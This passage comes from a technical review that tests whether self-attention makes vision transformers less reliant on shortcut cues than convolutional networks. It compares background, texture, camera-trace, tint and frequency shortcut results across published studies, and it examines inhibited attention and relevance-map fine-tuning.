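Larger filters also generally improved robustness, until the gains levelled off. The distance over which a layer combines information therefore seems to matter, and convolution can increase that distance without weights that depend on the image.

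These benchmarks test how well a model handles unusual images. Unlike Waterbirds, none of them trains the model on a cue that predicts the label and then reverses that cue at test time, so a network could do well on all of them and still learn to classify birds by whether there is water in the background.

### Digits, backgrounds and textures

Pinto and colleagues tested shortcut learning more directly, comparing six BiT models, three ConvNeXt models, two ViTs and two Swin transformers, all pre-trained on ImageNet-21k.

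Their first experiment tested whether the models relied on an easy cue or a difficult one. Each image joined a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class paired a 0 with a car, and every image in the other paired a 1 with a truck, so a model could learn the task perfectly from either half. After three epochs of fine-tuning, the researchers randomised the digits and the photographs in the test images separately. If accuracy fell to about 50%, the model had been relying on the half they randomised.

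Twelve of the thirteen models scored between 48.1% and 48.8% with random digits and at least 99.6% with random photographs, so they had learned the digit and effectively ignored the vehicle. The other model, ViT-L/16, scored 52.8% with random digits and 95.7% with random photographs, so it used the photograph a little.

Attention maps of ViT-B/16 showed no particular focus in the first layer, but in later layers attention increasingly gathered around the digit, a compact object that was the shortcut. This fits the earlier analysis of training, in which attention shifts towards whatever lowers the loss most, and the model may learn to use the digit first.

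The experiment is harsher than Waterbirds because its training images contain no exceptions to the pairing of digit and vehicle. The digit predicts every training label, so using the vehicle instead would not improve training accuracy. The result shows that self-attention has no built-in preference for the vehicle, the more complex cue, but the experiment doesn't test how well each architecture learns from a few exceptions.

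Pinto and colleagues tested reliance on backgrounds with ImageNet-9 and reliance on texture with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The cue-conflict score is the percentage of images that a model classifies by shape, so a higher score means less reliance on texture.

| Family | Accuracy on random backgrounds | Background gap (lower is better) | Cue-conflict score (higher is better) |
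|---|---|---|---|
| BiT (convolutional) | 75.1–80.2% | 4.5–7.0 points | 31.1–37.2% |
| ConvNeXt (convolutional) | 90.4–92.3% | 2.9–3.6 points | 30.6–37.0% |
| ViT (transformer) | 88.0–90.1% | 4.0–4.3 points | 30.8–47.2% |
| Swin (transformer) | 86.5–88.5% | 4.5 points | 27.0–30.1% |

The transformers had smaller background gaps than most BiT models, but ConvNeXt, which does not use self-attention, had the smallest gaps. Comparing ViT only with BiT would have seemed to support the proposal.

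The gap is only a rough measure because it depends on a model's initial accuracy. Switching from same-class to random backgrounds raised ConvNeXt-B's error rate by more than half, from 6.1% to 9.6%, and BiT-R50x3's by a third, from 14.9% to 19.8%. BiT-R50x3 has the larger gap, but by this relative measure it depends less on backgrounds than ConvNeXt-B does.

Results also vary between trained versions of the same architecture. ViT-L/16 had a gap of 4.0 points in this study and 6.8 in Paul and Chen's, even though both studies used versions pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. This 2.8-point difference is larger than any difference between a transformer and a ConvNeXt model in the table.

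ViT-L/16 scored highest on textures by a wide margin, at 47.2%, but another transformer, Swin-B, scored lowest, at 27.0%. ViT-B/16 scored about the same as ConvNeXt-B. Self-attention alone is evidently not enough to make a model rely on shape.

Pinto and colleagues also examined how well models detect images from unfamiliar classes, where Paul and Chen had also reported a large lead for transformers. They found that the measure used, the area under the precision-recall curve, exaggerated the difference. The smallest BiT model scored 23% and ViT-L/16 scored 65% when unfamiliar images counted as the positive class, but they scored 90% and 98% when familiar images did. On AUROC, which does not depend on this choice, ConvNeXt-XL (90.0%) nearly matched ViT-L/16 (90.6%), though the smallest BiT model was still far behind (65.2%). Neither family was consistently better at matching its confidence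 to its accuracy, or at giving wrong answers lower confidence.

ConvNeXt-B did better than Swin-B on ImageNet-9, with a background gap of 3.5 points against 4.5, but on Waterbirds Ghosal and colleagues found Swin well ahead in worst-group accuracy after the same kind of pre-training. An architecture may do well on one test and not the other because ImageNet-9 measures how much a finished classifier depends on the backgrounds in ordinary photographs, while Waterbirds measures what a model learns during fine-tuning when the background almost always predicts the label.

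### Noise on the object and on the background

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues compared transformers and convolutional networks in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) by adding noise to one part of an image at a time. They outlined the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs from ten broad classes, such as birds, ships and trucks. They froze each pre-trained network and trained only a linear classifier on its features. All models then reached at least 90% accuracy on clean images, so their accuracy differed little before noise was added.

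If a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background and ā their average, the relative foreground sensitivity is

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā))

The denominator is the largest difference possible for that average, so the result lies between −1 and 1. If a model scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, the average is 70% and RFS is 0.2/0.6 ≈ 0.33. A positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background, which suggests that the model relies more on the object.

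At low noise levels, transformers sometimes had lower values than ResNets. As the noise increased, the transformers' values rose while the ResNets' stayed about the same. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers adapt their attention to the amount of noise, but they infer this from accuracy, not attention weights. The measure is also less reliable at low noise, because it divides one small number by another when both accuracies are close to 100%.

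Training had a clear effect within each family. DeiT had much lower values than ViT, although their architectures are nearly the same. ViT was pre-trained on more data, while DeiT was trained with heavier augmentation, which Moayeri and colleagues suspect made DeiT more sensitive to backgrounds. ResNets trained to resist adversarial attacks had the lowest values, well below those of ordinary ResNets.

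Patch size also mattered, and a design choice that helps with one kind of robustness can evidently hurt another. Enlarging ViT's patches from 16 to 32 pixels lowered its relative foreground sensitivity, whereas larger patches made Wang and colleagues' convolutional networks more robust to corruptions and changes of style.

One result favours transformers more clearly. When Moayeri and colleagues painted the backgrounds grey and trained new linear classifiers on these images, only the classifiers using transformer features were still highly accurate. They conclude that a change in one region disturbs a transformer's representation of other regions less than it disturbs a ResNet's. That would be an advantage, but the test used unfamiliar grey areas, which ResNets are known to handle poorly, and it doesn't show which model ignores a natural background that predicts the label.

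Grad-CAM maps did not reveal these differences. On average, they overlapped with the objects to a similar degree across models, even though the models differed greatly in sensitivity to noise.

### Texture, shape and the reliability of a cue

A low cue-conflict score does not necessarily mean that a model depends on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the misleading texture appears in the background of the test images as well as on the object. A convolutional network that adds up evidence over all positions therefore receives much more evidence for the texture's class than for the shape's. The textures also contain colours and fragments of shape.

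Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept. To remove texture, they smoothed surfaces while preserving edges. To disrupt local shape, they cut each image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces.

A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% with local shape disrupted. A modern training recipe raised the second figure to 62%, a gain of 34 points with the same architecture. On the same local shape test, ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65% and human participants kept 76%. Architecture has some influence too, since convolutional designs such as EfficientNet and MobileNet still depended strongly on local shape even with modern training.

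How reliably a cue predicts the label can matter more than either. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) controlled how often a texture matched the correct label during training. They then tested the models on images whose shape and texture pointed to different labels. The models had to recognise simple shapes in the first experiment, and digits in the second, after pre-training and one further epoch of training with a biased texture.

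| Training | Model | Correct answers on conflicting images | Answers that follow the texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, highly predictive texture | Small convolutional network | 5.6% | 87.9% |
| Shapes, highly predictive texture | Small vision transformer | 3.8% | 93.7% |
| Digits, texture matched 25% of the time in pre-training | Small convolutional network | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Digits, texture matched 25% of the time in pre-training | Small attention model | 95.4% | 1.8% |
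| Digits, texture always matched in pre-training | Small convolutional network | 3.2% | 90.1% |
| Digits, texture always matched in pre-training | Small attention model | 48.0% | 40.1% |

Both models learned the shortcut almost completely in the shape task. In the digit task, the attention model was much more robust, but its accuracy still halved when the texture became fully predictive. This suggests that the advantage of attention depends on the details of the task and the models.

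Park and colleagues also added textures to CIFAR-10 photographs and trained linear classifiers on the raw pixels and on frozen features from ResNets, ConvNeXt and several transformers. Raising how often the texture matched the label from 10% to 100% cut average accuracy on images where the two conflicted from 56.9% to 11.4%. Good pre-trained features did not stop the classifiers from using the texture when it always matched the label.

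### Backgrounds in newer comparisons

Large-scale pre-training does not consistently make transformers robust to backgrounds. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) found larger background gaps on ImageNet-9 for transformers pre-trained with DINOv2 than for convolutional networks and transformers trained only on ImageNet-1k with modern recipes. A DINOv2 model fine-tuned on bird photographs scored 2 points higher than its frozen counterpart on ordinary test images but lower on Waterbird200, a test of background reliance, which the paper attributes to overfitting to background cues. In Ghosal and colleagues' study, by contrast, fine-tuning greatly improved ViT's worst-group accuracy, so the effect of fine-tuning is not consistent either.

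Changing the training images helps both transformers and convolutional networks. *ForAug* (2025) introduced an augmentation method that controls an object's background and position in the image. It generally made ViTs, Swin transformers and ResNets more robust. It also made accuracy depend less on whether the object was in the centre.

The best recent evidence in favour of transformers comes from video. *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset* (2025) pairs recordings of wild animals with recordings of the empty background, so researchers can measure how well a model recognises behaviour from the background alone. The ratio of background-only performance to performance on videos with animals was about 13% lower for MViT-V2, a transformer that processes video at several scales, than for a three-dimensional ResNet-50, and about 30% lower than for a two-dimensional one. MViT-V2 and the three-dimensional ResNet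 performed about equally well when training and test videos came from overlapping locations, but the transformer did much better when the locations were different.

One would expect this pattern if the transformer relied less on the scenery. However, the comparison is between complete models, and MViT-V2 differs from a ResNet in much more than self-attention.

### Separating attention, locality and training

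The training recipe has the best-supported effect, because researchers have changed it while keeping the architecture the same. It accounts for the 34-point improvement in Burgert and colleagues' ResNet-50. It probably also accounts for much of the difference between DeiT and ViT in Moayeri and colleagues' noise test, although these models also differ in pre-training data. Many of the reported gaps between transformers and convolutional networks are smaller than the ResNet-50 improvement.

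The evidence is mixed on whether combining information over longer distances helps. Larger filters made Wang and colleagues' networks more robust, which suggests that it does. But ConvNeXt had smaller background gaps than ViT even though its filters cover only 7 by 7 positions, and Swin did well on Waterbirds with attention restricted to small windows. When Shi and colleagues restricted a transformer's attention in the same way, its highest-scoring patch fell on the object more often, but ordinary accuracy dropped. A longer range may improve recognition in general without making a model less dependent on backgrounds.

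The evidence rules out the stronger versions of the claim that self-attention itself protects against shortcuts. Transformers can learn a shortcut as completely as convolutional networks do, and convolutional networks can match or beat them on several robustness tests. Self-attention may still have a smaller benefit, particularly when a model learns from a few exceptions after large-scale pre-training, as on Waterbirds. To test for it, researchers could build two networks that differ only in whether their layers mix positions by self-attention or by large convolutional filters. They would need to pre-train both on ImageNet-21k, tune the training recipe separately for each, and compare their worst-group accuracy after fine-tuning on Waterbirds over several runs.

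## Shortcuts that have no location of their own

In a Waterbirds image, the bird and the background mostly occupy different patches, so a model that attends only to the bird takes in little of the background. Many other shortcut features lie on the same patches as the object, so a model can't separate them from the object by choosing which patches to attend to.

| Kind of cue | Where it lies | Examples |
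|---|---|---|
| Separate | On patches that don't show the object | Water behind a bird, a watermark in a corner |
| Overlapping | On the patches that show the object | The texture of an animal's coat, a person's gender when the label is hair colour |
| Image-wide | On every patch | A colour tint, traces of a camera or of file compression, some frequency patterns |

Some shortcuts are only partly separate from the target feature in location. In CelebA, gender shows in the face but also in the length and cut of the hair, so a model that attended only to the hair could still pick it up. ViT-B/16's lead over the BiT models on CelebA is therefore harder to attribute to patch selection than its lead on Waterbirds.

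### What patch weights can exclude

Suppose the token of patch j is the sum of a core part c_j and a cue part s_j. If W is the value matrix and A_j is the class token's attention weight on patch j, the patches contribute

Σ_j A_j W(c_j + s_j) = W Σ_j A_j c_j + W Σ_j A_j s_j

A separate cue has s_j = 0 on the object's patches, so the last term is zero when all the weight is on the object. An overlapping cue is present wherever the core part is, so any weight on one is also weight on the other. An image-wide cue has the same s on every patch, so the last term is Ws times the total weight on the patches, however the model divides that weight among them. The class token can reduce this term only by giving more weight to itself, which also reduces what it takes from the object.

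The table shows this for one object patch and one background patch, which together receive all the attention weight. The core part has a strength of 1 on the object patch, and the cue has a strength of 1 wherever it occurs.

| Cue | Core and cue collected, object weight 0.5 | Core and cue collected, object weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Overlapping | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
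| Image-wide | 0.5 and 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.0 |

Attending to the object helps slightly against an image-wide cue, because the class token collects more of the object while the cue stays constant. But the ratio of core features to cue can't exceed the ratio in the best single patch. The same limit applies to cues that overlap the object, although patches may differ in how much of each they contain. For example, if an animal's texture fills its flank and its shape shows mainly at the outline, attention to the outline would favour shape.

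Other parts of the network can remove such cues by selecting features within a token. The value matrix can map the cue's direction to zero, a feed-forward network can suppress it, and the final classifier can give it no weight. A convolutional network has similar options, and it can also cancel a uniform tint when it combines positions, for example with a filter that subtracts the left pixel from the right one. Softmax weights can't do this because they are all positive. A vision transformer could still cancel the tint when it turns pixels into tokens, since that step works like a large filter.

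The inhibited self-attention of van der Wal and colleagues combines the usual softmax with a "softmin", which favours the lowest scores. In principle, attention weights that summed to zero over the patches would cancel a uniform tint and preserve differences between patches.

An attention map is also unlikely to reveal an image-wide cue. If normalisation is ignored, a uniform tint adds the same amount to the class token's score for every patch in the first layer, so the softmax still divides attention among the patches in the same way. A model could therefore rely on the tint while its attention map highlights the bird. Other explanation methods have similar limitations. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on known artificial cues. The explanations they tested were ineffective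 when the user did not know which cue to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background.

### Camera and compression traces

Cameras and image software leave faint traces throughout a photograph. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tests whether 47 pre-trained encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of features) preserve these traces. It trains a linear classifier on each frozen encoder's features to predict how the image was processed (JPEG compression, sharpening, resizing) or taken (camera make and model, exposure, aperture).

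The encoders included transformers and convolutional networks trained with labels, with captions, or by self-supervision, which uses neither. Caption-trained models generally revealed the most about how an image had been processed, and self-supervised models the least. With caption-trained models, the accuracy of predicting compression, sharpening and resizing on ImageNet could exceed 80%.

For the camera tests, Ramos and colleagues masked the central 95% of each photograph so that the classifier could not rely on the subject. On a 224-pixel image, this leaves a border about three pixels wide. With every caption-trained model, the classifier still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, against 11% by chance, and with some models it exceeded 30%. The trace is evidently present even at the edge of the picture, outside the area that attention to the object would cover.

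Another test, on unmasked photographs, measured how often an image's ten nearest neighbours in feature space came from the same type of camera, smartphone or non-smartphone.

| Encoder | Architecture | Training | Neighbours from the same camera type |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Transformer | Captions | 70.0% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Transformer | Captions | 59.0% |
| MoCo v3 ViT-B | Transformer | Self-supervised | 58.3% |
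| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | Labels | 57.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | Transformer | Self-supervised | 54.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | Transformer | Labels | 53.1% |

The transformers have both the highest and the lowest scores, so self-attention doesn't determine how strongly a model encodes the camera. Architecture may still matter, because label-trained ConvNeXt models tended to score higher than label-trained ViTs. In the processing tests, ConvNeXt also received larger images (384 pixels wide rather than 224), which could preserve more of the traces. But the camera tests with masking used the same image size for all encoders, and ConvNeXt still tended to score high.

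The traces can also affect what a model recognises. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used each photograph to search for its counterpart. Some encoders almost always succeeded when the other candidates came from a different type of camera than the query, but success could fall below 85% when they came from the same type.

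In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) proposed that encoders learn these traces because they help predict the labels, since people tend to photograph or process some subjects in particular ways. They measured the association between compression settings and labels with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1, and found values of 0.047 in ImageNet-1k and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k. ViT, Swin, FlexiViT (a transformer that accepts several patch sizes) and ConvNeXt were all more sensitive to the traces after pre-training on ImageNet-21k. This larger dataset also made transformers more robust on Waterbirds, so more pre-training data can reduce reliance on one shortcut and increase reliance on another.

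The two datasets differ in many other ways, so Stojnić and colleagues also controlled the association between compression and class directly. They assigned one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet class and varied how many of its images had that setting. As the association grew stronger, a ResNet-50's features revealed more about compression, and its accuracy on ordinary test images eventually fell. Its accuracy rose on test images with the same association as the training set, as expected if the network used compression as a shortcut. ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16 also became more sensitive to compression as the association grew stronger.

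They then examined the five blocks of the ResNet-50. After ordinary training, information about compression and resizing increased up to the third block and then declined. After training with a strong association between compression and labels, this information kept increasing. The ResNet-50, which has no self-attention, therefore learned to keep an image-wide cue in its deeper layers when the cue predicted the label and to discard it when it was of little use.

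Stojnić and colleagues also tested two remedies on a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet-1k. One added colour changes, blurring and greyscale conversion to the training images. The other added a linear layer after the finished network and trained that layer to make compression settings hard to predict from the features. The first three columns of results give a linear classifier's accuracy in predicting each trace, so lower is better.

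| Remedy | Compression (chance 17%) | Resizing (chance 33%) | Camera make (chance 11%) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 63.4% | 23.8% | 78.2% |
| Augmentation | 30.7% | 53.1% | 21.4% | 77.3% |
| Linear layer | 31.2% | 56.1% | 19.4% | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 46.9% | 18.9% | 76.5% |

The linear layer receives one feature vector for the whole image, so it can't select patches. It reduces the traces by changing the features, which the attention formula suggests is necessary for an image-wide cue. The layer also reduced sensitivity in pre-trained transformers, including CLIP, ViT and DINOv2.

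### A tint for each class

A colour tint is a simpler image-wide cue. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) added a class-specific tint to the labelled training images and left the test images unchanged. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) uses a similar test based on CIFAR-10.

*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to 100 ImageNet classes. It compares DeiT-S with its own model, the Foveated Dynamic Transformer (FDT), which adds two modules inspired by human vision to the same architecture. In each block, a "foveation" module uses small convolutions to combine neighbouring tokens at several scales before computing queries, keys and values. A "fixation" module then selects which tokens the block will process, and the others pass to the next block unchanged.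 A budget sets the target share of tokens to select.

The table gives accuracy on ordinary, untinted test images, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Budget | Trained on ordinary images | Trained on tinted images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | – | 80.9% | 53.5% | 27.4 points |
| FDT | 20% | 75.4% | 44.8% | 30.6 points |
| FDT | 50% | 81.9% | 56.5% | 25.4 points |
| FDT | 80% | 84.0% | 61.1% | 22.9 points |
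| FDT | 100% | 84.5% | 62.4% | 22.1 points |

FDT with a budget of 50% scores 3.0 points higher than DeiT-S after training on tinted images. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that processing selected regions can reduce reliance on misleading features. In principle, leaving out background tokens could help slightly, because the model would take in more of the object for the same amount of tint.

But the full-budget model processes every token and does best. Reducing its budget to 50% lowers accuracy by 2.6 points after ordinary training and 5.9 points after tinted training, so selecting tokens seems to make the model more vulnerable to the tint. The full-budget model's improvement over DeiT-S must come from the foveation module, the only other addition. The module may help because its convolutions can subtract neighbouring tokens from each other, which would cancel a uniform tint, but Akkaya and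 colleagues did not test this. The module also improves ordinary accuracy by 3.6 points, so part of the 8.9-point gain on the tint test may come from generally better recognition.

The test also doesn't measure how often a model follows a misleading tint, because the test images are untinted. DeiT-S classified more than half of them correctly, so it had learned a good deal about the objects even though every training image had its class's tint. One likely reason is that 100 tints are hard to tell apart when the photographs vary in colour.

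### Frequency shortcuts

An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns that differ in frequency and direction. Each wave extends over the whole image, but several can combine to form a local texture such as a zebra's stripes. A frequency shortcut is a small set of these waves that is enough for a network to recognise a class. Such shortcuts can therefore spread across the whole image or overlap with the object.

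To find shortcuts in an image's frequencies, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, removed one frequency at a time from a class's images and measured how much the loss increased. They then filtered all test images to keep only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for that class. With only the zebra class's frequencies left, a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes still recognised 80% of the zebras, but it also labelled 12% of the other images "zebra". It also confidently classified a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra.

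Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues also tested whether a ViT-Base could use frequencies they had identified with a ResNet-18, which they had trained with stylised images as augmentation. The table shows the two classes they highlight for the transformer.

| Class whose frequencies remain | ResNet-18: class recognised | ResNet-18: other images given this label | ViT-Base: class recognised | ViT-Base: other images given this label |
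|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siamese cat | 98% | 55% | 82% | 22% |
| Container ship | 6% | 6% | 92% | 25% |

The Siamese cat result supports the paper's conclusion that shortcuts can transfer between architectures. The container ship result does not, because the ResNet-18 itself could hardly recognise ships from those frequencies. Both results do show that a transformer can recognise a class from a small part of the spectrum.

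In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) extended the search to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their method tries random groups of frequencies, keeps those that give the lowest loss and refines them in six stages, until about 5% of the spectrum remains. The table shows how many classes each model still recognises in more than a given share of the filtered images. CCT is a compact transformer that uses convolutions to create its tokens.

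| Model | More than 10% recognised | More than 50% recognised | More than 90% recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 classes | 22 classes | 1 class |
| ResNet-50 | 421 classes | 33 classes | 1 class |
| ViT-Base | 520 classes | 54 classes | 1 class |
| CCT | 781 classes | 142 classes | 3 classes |

The two transformers have more of these classes than the ResNets, though we would expect them to have fewer if self-attention protected against frequency shortcuts. But the counts don't establish that transformers rely more on such shortcuts. A model may recognise a filtered image because it normally uses only the frequencies that remain, or because it copes well with missing information. CCT and ResNet-50 have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (80.6% and 80.1%), yet CCT does much better on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C (57.7% against 48.9%). Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio also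 note that a strong frequency shortcut need not be the only information a model uses.

Performance on unusual images better indicates whether the shortcuts are harmful. On ordinary and corrupted photographs, which largely preserve texture, the models generally recognised the classes with frequency shortcuts better than the other classes. But on the renditions in ImageNet-R, both the transformers and the ResNets generally recognised those classes worse than the others.

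## Moving attention onto the object and measuring robustness

If attending to the object makes a vision transformer robust to shortcuts, moving its attention onto the object should make it more robust. Shi and colleagues moved the highest-scoring patch onto the object with LaSt-ViT, but they did not test the model on misleading backgrounds. Other researchers have measured both the shift in attention and the change in robustness.

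A method may change the map without changing what the prediction depends on. It may also add something else, such as object outlines or extra training, that improves robustness by itself.

### Inhibited self-attention

The inhibited self-attention (ISA) of van der Wal and colleagues replaces the usual softmax. For each token, they compute the softmax weights A⁺ and a second set of weights A⁻, the "softmin", which applies the softmax to the same scores with their signs reversed. They subtract a multiple of A⁻ from A⁺, replace anything below a tiny positive number ε with ε, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

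Ã_ij = max(A⁺_ij − α A⁻_ij, ε)

A_ij = Ã_ij / Σ_k Ã_ik

The model learns the strength of the inhibition, α, which starts at 1. The table shows the calculation for three patches.

| Patch | Score | Softmax | Softmin | Final weight, α = 0.5 | Final weight, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 2 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Reeds | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Water | 0 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

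The water loses its weight because it has the lowest score, and the formula doesn't use any information about which patch is background. If the water scored 2 and the bird 0, the water would get all the weight. The formula never gives a higher-scoring patch less weight than a lower-scoring one, so any shift towards objects has to come from what the model learns while training with it. The final weights are also never negative, so they can't cancel a cue that lies on every patch, such as a colour tint.

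To measure focus, van der Wal and colleagues introduced Attention-on-Objects (AoO), the share of a map's total value that lies on the object:

AoO = Σ_p M_p A_p / Σ_p A_p

Here A_p is the map's value at pixel p, and M_p is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. Before computing the share, they zero every value below a chosen percentage of the map's maximum. Suppose two bird patches have values of 1.0 and 0.3, and two water patches have 0.5 and 0.2. Without a threshold, AoO is 1.3/2.0 = 65%. With a threshold of 60%, only the brightest bird patch remains and AoO is 100%. At high thresholds, AoO therefore depends on a few bright spots. Despite its name, AoO uses relevance maps, not attention weights alone.

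They trained a small vision transformer (ViT-S/16) on ImageNet with and without inhibition, and computed AoO on about 12,500 validation images. Inhibition raised AoO by more than 25 points at high thresholds. However, the models in their accuracy tests average the patch tokens, and they trained separate versions with a class token for visualisation. The focus and robustness figures may therefore come from different networks.

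### Effects on watermarks and Waterbirds

Some ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, so a model can use the watermark as a shortcut for "carton". ImageNet-W adds such a watermark to the validation images. The watermark gap is a model's accuracy on ImageNet-W minus its accuracy on the original images, so a value closer to zero is better. The carton gap is the rise in accuracy on the carton class when the watermark is added, and a smaller rise suggests less reliance on the watermark.

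The comparison also includes DIFF-ViT, adapted from a language model design that computes two softmaxes, each from its own queries and keys, and subtracts one from the other. The last two columns give accuracy on Waterbirds. All figures are averages of three runs.

| Model | Watermark gap (points) | Carton gap (points) | ImageNet-R | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
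| ViT-S | −10.0 ± 0.8 | 28.7 ± 6.4 | 39.4% | 81.6% | 89.6% |
| DIFF-ViT-S | −10.0 ± 1.5 | 31.3 ± 1.2 | 39.2% | 82.9% | 89.5% |
| ISA-ViT-S | −9.3 ± 0.4 | 27.0 ± 3.1 | 40.4% | 83.8% | 89.2% |
| DeiT-S | −8.25 ± 1.0 | 28.7 ± 3.1 | 42.2% | 81.5% | 91.8% |
| ISA-DeiT-S | −7.84 ± 0.3 | 23.0 ± 3.1 | 42.9% | 83.5% | 90.9% |

Inhibition reduced the watermark's damage to ViT-S by only about 7% (0.7 of 10.0 points). The error ranges overlap, and with three runs per model, chance could easily produce a difference of this size. The drop in DeiT-S's carton gap, from 28.7 to 23.0 points, is somewhat stronger evidence of reduced reliance on the watermark. ViT-S improved most clearly on ImageNet-R, where its 1.0-point gain is well outside the error range of 0.1, but that dataset of paintings and other renditions doesn't test a particular shortcut.

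On Waterbirds, the 2.2-point gain for waterbirds on land corresponds to about 14 of the 642 test images, and the study gives no error ranges. Changes in the accuracy gap between water and land backgrounds offer some further support. For waterbirds, the gap shrank from 8.0 to 5.4 points in ViT-S and from 10.3 to 7.4 in DeiT-S. For landbirds, it shrank from 7.2 to 5.8 points in ViT-S but grew from 7.3 to 8.0 in DeiT-S.

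These Waterbirds scores come from linear probes on models pre-trained on ImageNet-1k and are not comparable with those of other studies. Ghosal and colleagues' linear probe on a ViT-S/16 pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k had a worst-group accuracy of 35.9%, compared with 81.6% here without inhibition. Differences in pre-training and probe training can evidently change worst-group accuracy about twenty times as much as inhibition did.

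DIFF-ViT improved focus with little gain in robustness. At high thresholds, its AoO levelled off at about 71%, roughly 5 points below ISA-ViT and about 20 points above the ordinary model. But its watermark gap was the same as the ordinary model's, its carton gap was slightly larger and its ImageNet-R accuracy was slightly lower. Only its accuracy on waterbirds on land improved, by 1.3 points.

Van der Wal and colleagues also built the three kinds of attention into DINO, an object detector unrelated to the training method of the same name. They tested it on COCO, a standard set of photographs, and on a version of COCO with the objects pasted onto scenes such as volcanoes and glaciers. They scored detection by mean average precision.

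| Attention in the detector | Attention on objects | Score, original backgrounds | Score, new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.5% | 38.2% | 37.5% |
| Differential | 39.4% | 37.7% | 37.7% |
| Inhibited | 44.6% | 38.6% | 38.6% |

The differential version attended to objects least but lost nothing when the backgrounds changed. But the ordinary version lost only 0.7 points, so this test leaves little room for any method to show an advantage.

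### Training the relevance map

A more direct approach is to penalise a model whenever its map marks the background. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, did this by briefly fine-tuning finished models. Let R be the relevance map for an image, S a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and S̄ the reverse of that mask. The loss has three terms:

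L_bg = MSE(R ⊙ S̄, 0)

L_fg = MSE(R ⊙ S, 1)

L_cls = CE(output, predicted class)

MSE is the mean squared error and CE is the cross-entropy. L_bg pushes relevance on the background towards 0, and L_fg pushes relevance on the object towards 1. L_cls makes the model more confident in the class it already predicts, which keeps accuracy from collapsing while the map changes. The total is

L = 0.8 (2 L_bg + 0.3 L_fg) + 0.2 L_cls

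The background term has almost seven times the weight of the object term, partly because a model should be able to use only some parts of an object.

Chefer and colleagues fine-tuned for 50 epochs on 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. The masks came from human annotators or from TokenCut, a method that finds objects using a self-supervised vision transformer. The table shows the overlap between relevance maps and object outlines before and after fine-tuning, along with accuracy on two difficult test sets, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. The accuracy figures are for human-drawn masks. ObjectNet contains objects photographed with controlled backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. AugReg models are vision transformers trained with a different augmentation recipe.

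| Model | Overlap with the object | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 58.3% → 65.8% | 16.0% → 24.1% | 35.1% → 42.2% |
| ViT-Large | 54.4% → 66.4% | 19.0% → 25.2% | 37.4% → 42.5% |
| AugReg-Small | 57.7% → 67.7% | 13.0% → 18.2% | 34.3% → 38.7% |
| AugReg-Base | 57.1% → 64.6% | 23.9% → 31.3% | 41.4% → 47.1% |
| AugReg-Large | 43.6% → 61.0% | 34.7% → 42.1% | 46.5% → 51.6% |
| DeiT-Small | 60.7% → 64.0% | 8.3% → 10.1% | 28.3% → 31.6% |
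| DeiT-Base | 61.6% → 64.7% | 12.9% → 17.2% | 31.4% → 35.9% |

Focus and accuracy on unusual images rose together in all seven models, as the proposal predicts, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell by an average of 0.8 points. If better focus caused the gains in accuracy, we would also expect larger gains in focus to bring larger gains in accuracy. The DeiT models fit this pattern, with the smallest gains in overlap and on ImageNet-A, but the other five models show no such pattern. AugReg-Large's overlap rose by 17.4 points and ViT-Base's by 7.5, yet ViT-Base gained slightly more on ImageNet-A and 2.0 points more on ObjectNet.

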